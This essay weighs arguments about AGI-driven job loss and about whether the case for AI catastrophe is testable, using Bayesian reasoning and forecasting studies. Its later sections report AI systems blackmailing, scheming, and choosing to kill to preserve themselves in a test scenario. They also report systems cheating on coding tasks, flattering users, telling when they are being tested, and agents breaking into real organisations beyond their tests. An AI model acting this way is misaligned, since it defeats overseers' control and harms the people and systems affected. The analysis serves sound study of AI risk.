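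### Whether full automation is inevitable

The strongest case that mass job loss is unavoidable comes from Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded the company Mechanize. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that the company aims for the "full automation of all work". Mechanize plans to supply AI developers with environments where their systems can practise tasks, so its founders have a financial interest in the prediction.

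Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that people discover technologies in an order they don't choose. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to produce aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs, like Europeans, had irrigation, street grids, taxes and standing armies before the two societies had any contact.

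They accept that governments have held back nuclear power and human cloning. But countries that give up nuclear power can burn coal or gas, and cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They think nuclear weapons are a better comparison because they have no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent this.

They argue that full automation would be similarly hard to give up. Even with better vacuum cleaners, you still need one cleaner in every room, whereas you can build a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms at once without help. A country that allowed only the vacuum cleaners would fall behind one that allowed the robots.

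The historical examples support the claim that somebody will probably invent a useful technology once it becomes possible, but they are weaker evidence about how people will use it. Several countries have nuclear weapons, but none has used them in a war since 1945. A country might build cleaning robots and still require human judges, as Korinek and Suh suggest. Luke Drago, who co-founded an AI company, also rejects the idea that the path of technology is fixed, arguing in his essay *Technocalvinism* that people can speed up some technologies relative to others.

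In Barnett's own estimates, the outcome depends partly on people's choices. He put the chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years at one in three, and his reasons for not going higher included customers who prefer human workers and laws that protect those workers. Competition between countries could weaken such laws, but how quickly is an empirical question. The example of the cleaning robot also assumes that the robot costs less than the cleaner.

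In *Life after work* (2025), the founders of Mechanize expect wages to collapse but most people to become much richer, living on investments and government payments. They compare humanity with the citizens of Qatar, who make up about 6% of the country's workforce and receive minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month while migrants do most of the work. They calculate that if AI made the American economy ten times as large and tax revenue grew in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

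The money would exist in such an economy, but people would receive it only if they owned shares or had a government that taxed the owners. Migrants in Qatar, for example, live in a rich country but are not eligible for most of its benefits. Barnett and his co-founders expect redistribution to continue because rich countries have spent a growing share of their income on welfare for a century. They take this as evidence that the wealthy can't prevent redistribution. But welfare spending grew while companies and governments depended on people's work, and Thompson and colleagues fear that the owners of AI could gain overwhelming political power. The founders say the risk to people without assets is small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies", which excludes most of the world's people.

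### What employment data can show

The evidence so far is about much less capable systems. The economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated a study of American employment in August 2026, in a paper whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement". They found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

We can't tell from a gap of this kind how many jobs have disappeared. If employment among the peers stayed at 100, employment in the exposed group would be 81. If employment among the peers rose to 120, the same 19% gap would put the exposed group at about 97. Companies might also have hired fewer young people in these jobs for reasons unrelated to AI. But a gap among young workers without widespread displacement is roughly what we would expect if employers were using AI for some beginners' tasks and still needed experienced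 people.

The number of jobs lost can't be inferred from the share of work that AI does. Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* predicts that AI will soon write the vast majority of code but concedes that most software jobs won't immediately disappear. Compilers already write nearly all machine code, and programmers moved on to other work. An AGI in Barnett's sense could do that other work too, so the history of compilers gives little reason to expect that programmers would keep their jobs after AGI.

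The data therefore can't confirm or refute a prediction about AGI, because they reflect employers' choices in 2026, at 2026 prices, between people and systems that still need people to direct or check much of their work. Even many years of rising wages would not settle the question. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital per worker and tasks that depend strongly on one another, wages rise faster and faster until machines can do about 80% of the tasks, and soon afterwards fall by about 85%.

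## Whether the arguments can be tested

People can expect to see whether AGI ends most employment. The prediction that a superintelligence will kill everybody is harder to check, because nobody would be left to record the result if it came true, and no number of safe years before a superintelligence arrives would disprove it if it were false. Some critics think this is reason enough to reject the argument.

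### The charge

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation could contradict it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because somebody might find a black one. Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky and Soares's case fails this standard. They want a theory of how training shapes an AI's motives that also makes predictions about today's systems, so people can check it before relying on it. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an existing unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. In the chapter that explains why AIs will have the wrong goals, Barnett and colleagues found a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company, and almost no experiments.

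Barnett and colleagues also object that Yudkowsky and Soares, who were writing about AI long before language models existed, did not foresee that such capable systems would be so easy to make friendly. When the systems arrived, Yudkowsky and Soares maintained that their theory had always been compatible with them. Barnett and colleagues compare this way of arguing to theology, with its long chains of reasoning about ideal and immensely powerful beings.

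(Their company, Mechanize, also gives them a financial reason to want the argument for catastrophe to fail, but that doesn't tell us whether it does.)

Barnett had made a similar demand earlier, in an online discussion of MIRI's strategy. He argued that anyone whose model justifies near-certainty about extinction should be able to use it to make surprising predictions about what will happen before then. This seems reasonable, because an astronomer who calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also tell us where to look for it next month. If she couldn't, we would wonder how she knew about the impact.

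### Predicting the end without the path

Yudkowsky answers that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it, which is sometimes true. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can predict the minute in which it will decay, but its chance of surviving an hour is (1/2)^60, less than one in a billion billion. A beginner playing chess against Stockfish can't predict its moves but can be sure of losing.

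Barnett accepts that such cases exist and asks why AI should be one of them. Physicists know the half-life because they have watched huge numbers of atoms decay, and people expect Stockfish to win because it has won a great many games. Nobody has a similar record for superintelligences. The comparison with chess also assumes that people and AI are in a contest that only one side can win, that each side acts as a single player, that the AI wants to win, and that winning means killing people rather than, say, getting richer than they are. The argument for catastrophe needs all of these premises, and the comparison can't support them because it already assumes them.

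A good theory usually implies something about the intermediate stages, even when the final outcome is easier to predict. Climate scientists who forecast the average temperature for 2100 also forecast the averages for 2040 and 2070, though they can't forecast the weather on a particular day in 2040. Yudkowsky and Soares need not provide a date or a technical blueprint, but they could be expected to predict, for instance, whether more capable systems will disobey their makers more or less often than weaker ones.

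### Falsifiable compared with what

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who takes the danger seriously, objects that it makes no sense to call a theory unfalsifiable on its own. He says two theories are falsifiable relative to each other if we expect to find evidence that favours one of them. In his example, a dog is in a burning house, and somebody warns that the fire will spread, the room will get hotter and the dog will die. A neighbour who expects the fire to go out will soon turn out to be wrong. A second neighbour agrees that the fire will spread but thinks the dog will somehow survive. Nothing can settle that disagreement until the dog dies or survives, but this is equally true of both views, so the second neighbour can't use it as an objection to the warning.

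In Kokotajlo's view, people who feared AGI made testable predictions that contradicted the views of those who thought it was impossible in our lifetimes or expected AI to remain a passive tool. He complains that many critics have since accepted that AGI is coming and now say that the rest of the argument is unfalsifiable.

Falsifiability is usually defined as a property of a single theory, and a claim can be falsifiable even when its negation is not. For example, one discovery would refute the claim that nobody will ever find life on another planet, but no finite search could refute the claim that somebody eventually will. This asymmetry is little help here, because nobody would be alive to observe the event that would refute "superintelligence will never kill everyone."

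Kokotajlo's reply therefore succeeds against anyone who rejects the argument for catastrophe just because it is hard to test. It doesn't justify near-certainty of catastrophe, though, because observations that both theories predict are not evidence for one over the other. We are sure about the dog only because we know what fire does to animals, and Kokotajlo admits that the dispute is over whether AI resembles the fire.

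Another reply is that some steps don't need testing. One reader of the essay by Barnett and colleagues commented on the Effective Altruism Forum that it is "silly" to answer a logical argument by pointing to a lack of empirical evidence. That is right about the step from premises to conclusion. We can check whether the argument about Anna and Ben is valid, and whether the proofs of the power-seeking theorems are correct, without an experiment. But the premises about what training does to an AI are claims about the world, so they need evidence. The reader also argues that if people can think of a way for a model to deceive its trainers, they should worry that a future model will find it too. This is a good reason to investigate, but we can't use it to estimate how likely the deception is.

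A claim that nobody can test may still be true. Before 1959 nobody could check what was on the far side of the Moon, but some guesses about it were correct. An untestable claim is more suspicious when somebody makes it with great confidence.

### How far an observation should move us

Most evidence makes a theory more or less probable without refuting it. The labels "falsifiable" and "unfalsifiable" obscure this because they suggest that evidence either refutes a theory or has no effect on it. We can measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one theory than under its rival. Multiplying our initial odds between the two theories by this ratio gives the odds after the observation.

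Suppose Clara thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that current training methods produce dangerous goals. A new model then lies to its testers. If this result is 90% likely under the theory of dangerous goals and 80% likely under the rival theory, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. Clara's odds become 1.125 to 9, so her probability rises from 10% to only 11.1%. She would need 19 independent observations of this strength to think that dangerous goals were more likely than not.

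If the model doesn't lie, the ratio is 0.1/0.2, or one half. Her odds fall to 1 to 18, and her probability falls to about 5.3%. Before the test, she should expect the model to lie with probability

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.81

and the average of her two possible conclusions is

0.81 × 11.1% + 0.19 × 5.3% ≈ 10%

which is where she started. This is always so, because if she expected the test to raise her estimate on average, she should have raised it already. Anyone who would be more worried by one result must be less worried by the other.

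Yudkowsky and Soares come close to breaking this rule. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, they call language models "noisy sources of evidence" because companies have repeatedly trained them to seem friendly. A model's friendliness is therefore weak evidence about its goals. But Yudkowsky and Soares count misbehaviour as evidence for their theory.

They can consistently do both, up to a point. Suppose a model with dangerous goals has a 30% chance of blackmailing somebody in a certain test, while a model with safe goals has a 1% chance. Blackmail then multiplies the odds of dangerous goals by 30, whereas good behaviour multiplies them by only 0.7/0.99, or about 0.71. But good behaviour still counts for something, and it adds up. Ten independent tests without blackmail would divide the odds by about 32, which is enough to cancel one test with blackmail. (Millions of friendly chats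 are not millions of independent tests, since they may all have the same explanation.)

Barnett and colleagues compare the suspicion of hidden motives to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. Nobody should believe that without specific evidence. A generous coworker and a poisoner would both bring cookies, so the cookies hardly change the odds. We eat them because we know from long experience that poisoners are rare, but we have no such experience of superintelligences. So the example shows that Yudkowsky and Soares need separate evidence of hidden motives, but it doesn't show that such motives are unlikely.

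### Ice cream and gradient descent

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have the wrong goals mainly because of an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and it produced peacocks with enormous tails and people who love ice cream. Both would have been hard to predict from knowing only what natural selection rewards. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies are in the same position, and that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

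Companies train AI by gradient descent. A program measures how far a neural network's output is from what the trainers want, calculates how a small change to each of the network's internal numbers would affect that error, and adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce it. Barnett and colleagues argue that this process differs from evolution in a way that undermines the analogy between them. Natural selection can change only the genes, which hold far less information than a brain and nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent changes the network itself. That makes it more like a child's learning than like evolution. People raised in a culture that condemns lending money at interest reliably come to think it immoral, and Barnett and colleagues conclude that "you do get what you train for".

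S.K., who responded to the essay point by point on LessWrong, replies that this is false of extramarital sex. The example works better against a claim about behaviour than against one about belief, since someone who has an affair may still think it is wrong. But it still matters for AI risk, because an AI could likewise think killing people was wrong and do it anyway. S.K. also suggests that networks learn simple stand-ins for what their trainers want. For example, GPT-4o learned to flatter users because they approved of it, even though OpenAI's rules for its models forbade flattery.

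Barnett and colleagues are right that gradient descent offers finer control than natural selection. But it controls what the network does on the training examples, and quite different goals can produce the same behaviour there. The agent that collected keys and ignored the chests had behaved well in training. So we can't predict from either analogy how well an AI's goals will match its training.

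But the analogies suggest different predictions. If evolution is the better comparison, unwanted behaviour should keep appearing in new forms as AI systems become more capable and meet new situations. If a child's upbringing is the better comparison, better training should make it rarer. Barnett and colleagues think the record supports their view, because OpenAI's language models became far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as the company released models, noticed problems and fixed them.

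Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this record can reassure us. They argue that engineers can test their methods only while an AI is too weak to kill everyone, but the methods have to work the first time on an AI that is strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there will be a sharp line between the two. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to spend a long time in this middle range, where people can observe problems and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a story about enslaved dragons that will kill their masters once fully grown, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. This objection is fair, but Barnett and colleagues also rely on an example that doesn't exist, a population of genetically enhanced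 geniuses.

Gradual progress would give people more to observe, but an AI that behaves well only while it is weak would look just like a good one for most of that time. S.K. argues that present models couldn't survive without people and so would gain nothing by attacking humanity. The fact that they don't attack is therefore poor evidence about what stronger models will do. Researchers could try to tell the two kinds of AI apart by convincing a model that it had a real chance to escape. But S.K. thinks the leading models can probably tell when somebody is testing them, which would make a good result weaker evidence.

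### Six kinds of misbehaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from existing systems. In the online material for their book, they list six kinds of misbehaviour:

- Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and scheming, wrote self-spreading programs and left messages for itself.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic had invented.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
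- Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Language models drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI behaviours on the list are exactly what one would predict if AIs had "alien drives", and not at all what one would predict if it were easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that every item is typically human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter each other, and Hitler, whom the list also mentions, was human. They think the list supports a theory of "human drives" instead, and add that such behaviour is rare.

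Both sides are partly right, because they are comparing the alien theory with different rivals. Suppose we start by giving equal probability to alien drives, human drives and easy niceness, and that a list like this is 60% likely if AIs have either kind of drive and 10% likely if niceness is easy. After seeing the list, we should give 46% to alien drives, 46% to human drives and 8% to easy niceness. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how the same evidence can count heavily against the companies' optimism without favoring alien drives over human ones.

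To distinguish alien drives from human ones, we need behaviour that people seldom show. S.K. suggests GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, which led it to adopt a spiral-loving persona and get users to post messages about it on Reddit. Yudkowsky and Soares also point to the strange things models do in response to jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. Barnett and colleagues answer that we have no reason to expect people to surround a superintelligence with such prompts. But S.K. notes that Grok's outburst required no jailbreak. It apparently followed an ordinary instruction from xAI not to shy away from well-supported, politically incorrect claims.

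It is not clear how much depends on the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making people more intelligent, and Barnett and colleagues argue that creating superintelligent AIs should be just as acceptable if AIs are morally similar to people. Another reader on the Effective Altruism Forum considers the question a distraction, since a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also be dangerous. This seems right, because the argument for catastrophe requires only an AI whose goals conflict with ours. If AIs have human drives, Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong about why AI is dangerous, but it might still be dangerous.

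### Agents that went beyond their tests

More serious cases followed in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face and reported in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

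Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that training would give AIs drives that only mostly coincide with helpfulness. Barnett and colleagues predicted in November 2025 that the most plausible future risks would have direct precedents in existing systems. One of their examples was reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Agents that break into a company because they are curious about a scoring program fit both predictions, which are too general for anyone to calculate a likelihood ratio.

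METR's finding about motive is some reassurance that the agents were not already plotting against humanity, but the argument for catastrophe does not depend on such a plot. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, an AI with an ordinary goal may seek access that nobody has given it because the access is useful. The attack is therefore better evidence that capable agents will exceed their authority than evidence about whether they will one day take over.

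The behaviour of later agents could be more informative. Barnett and colleagues expect companies to learn from such failures and correct them. It will count in favour of this view if later agents are more capable but stop breaking into other people's systems even when they could, and in favour of Yudkowsky and Soares if every correction leads to a new kind of break-in. Supporters of Yudkowsky and Soares need to decide now whether fewer break-ins would reassure them. If they would attribute any decline to better concealment and learn nothing from it, they can't treat an increase as confirmation.

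METR's first *Frontier Risk Report* is more systematic. It considers separately what harm AI agents inside a company could do (means), why they might try (motive), and whether they would get the chance (opportunity), so one premise about dangerous AI can be tested without settling the others. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review unpublished evidence. One weakness is that the companies could decide which of their confidential evidence METR could publish.

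### An experiment on the disagreement

People who disagree about what past observations mean might still agree in advance about what future ones would mean. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tried this in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Over eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

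They defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people alive, or a tiny world economy, for at least a million years. The table gives each group's median forecasts.

| Forecast | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same (at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
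| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| By 2100, AI surpasses people's cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI replaces people as the main force that shapes the future | in 2450 | in 2045 |

The two groups agreed almost exactly about whether AI would become highly capable. They disagreed about what would follow, including how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. This is evidence against the view that the dispute is mainly about whether machines can be intelligent.

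The arguments changed few participants' minds. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because of how governments and the public had responded to AI. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's case well. One worried participant's summary of the sceptics' best points included the complaint that the arguments for risk rely on "vague, ambiguous concepts" like intelligence.

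The participants and organisers then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. They came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions. One of the strongest asked whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A yes would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations rather than theory, and a no would reassure the others. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would on average shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents' estimates only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

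Part of the explanation is arithmetic. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, because future estimates have to average out to the present one. Even the answer to a fairly informative question may not move a sceptic far. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic who starts at 1% and would move to 3.4% after a yes or 0.4% after a no. The yes would multiply the sceptic's odds of catastrophe by about 3.5, which makes it much stronger evidence than Clara's, but the sceptic would still be far below the worried group.

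People may also read the same answer differently. Told that an AI resisted being shut down, someone who already fears AI may imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless incident that only technically counts as resistance. The groups also wanted different evidence. The worried participants would learn most from progress in making AI safe, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies or from AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Neither group would learn much from AI's near-term economic effects or from many kinds of progress in its capabilities.

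The experiment had only 22 participants, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed, so we can't infer from it how common such stubbornness is. But an earlier, longer tournament had a similar result. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and superforecasters spent four months discussing threats to humanity, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side materially changed the other's views. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster.

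Scholars in other fields don't always settle their disagreements much better. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of researchers who had worked with their opponents said someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said no one had, and 41% said it was complicated. But some of those researchers could run studies together to find out when each theory held, which nobody can do with a superintelligence.

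A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that the worried group relied more on long theoretical arguments because sceptics can simply point out that no technology has ever wiped out humanity, whereas anyone who expects the future to be different has to explain why. Another reader agreed but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. Both points seem right. They suggest that the worried group has the harder case to make, but they don't imply that it is mistaken.

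Most of the questions will have answers by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much we should then trust the more accurate group's forecasts for 2100. Forecasting AI well over seven years is some evidence of good judgement, but a person could predict every new capability correctly and still be wrong about whether AI's goals would lead it to use those capabilities against us.

### Acting on a worry that nobody can fully test

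Adams objects that the worries are too hard to falsify to justify extreme measures. That is a claim about what to do, and we can't settle it just by working out how falsifiable the worries are. Even one of the sceptics in the forecasting project thought that governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity will die in the same way as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

Adams's case against the measures themselves is stronger. He describes a world authority with despotic powers that would have to stay in place until researchers had achieved many unspecified breakthroughs. He also objects that nobody would know how to test a proposed solution. If so, the authority might never have grounds to conclude that its work was finished, and people could live under it indefinitely because of a danger that might not exist.

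If nobody can test whether an AI is safe, a company can't show that its own AI is safe. The lack of a test is therefore a reason to be wary of both a permanent ban and a confident release. It is a much weaker objection to measures that would produce evidence, such as requiring companies to report break-ins by their AI agents and to let outsiders examine their models. These measures would cost far less than a ban, and governments could justify them without first deciding whether the risk is 0.12% or 20%.
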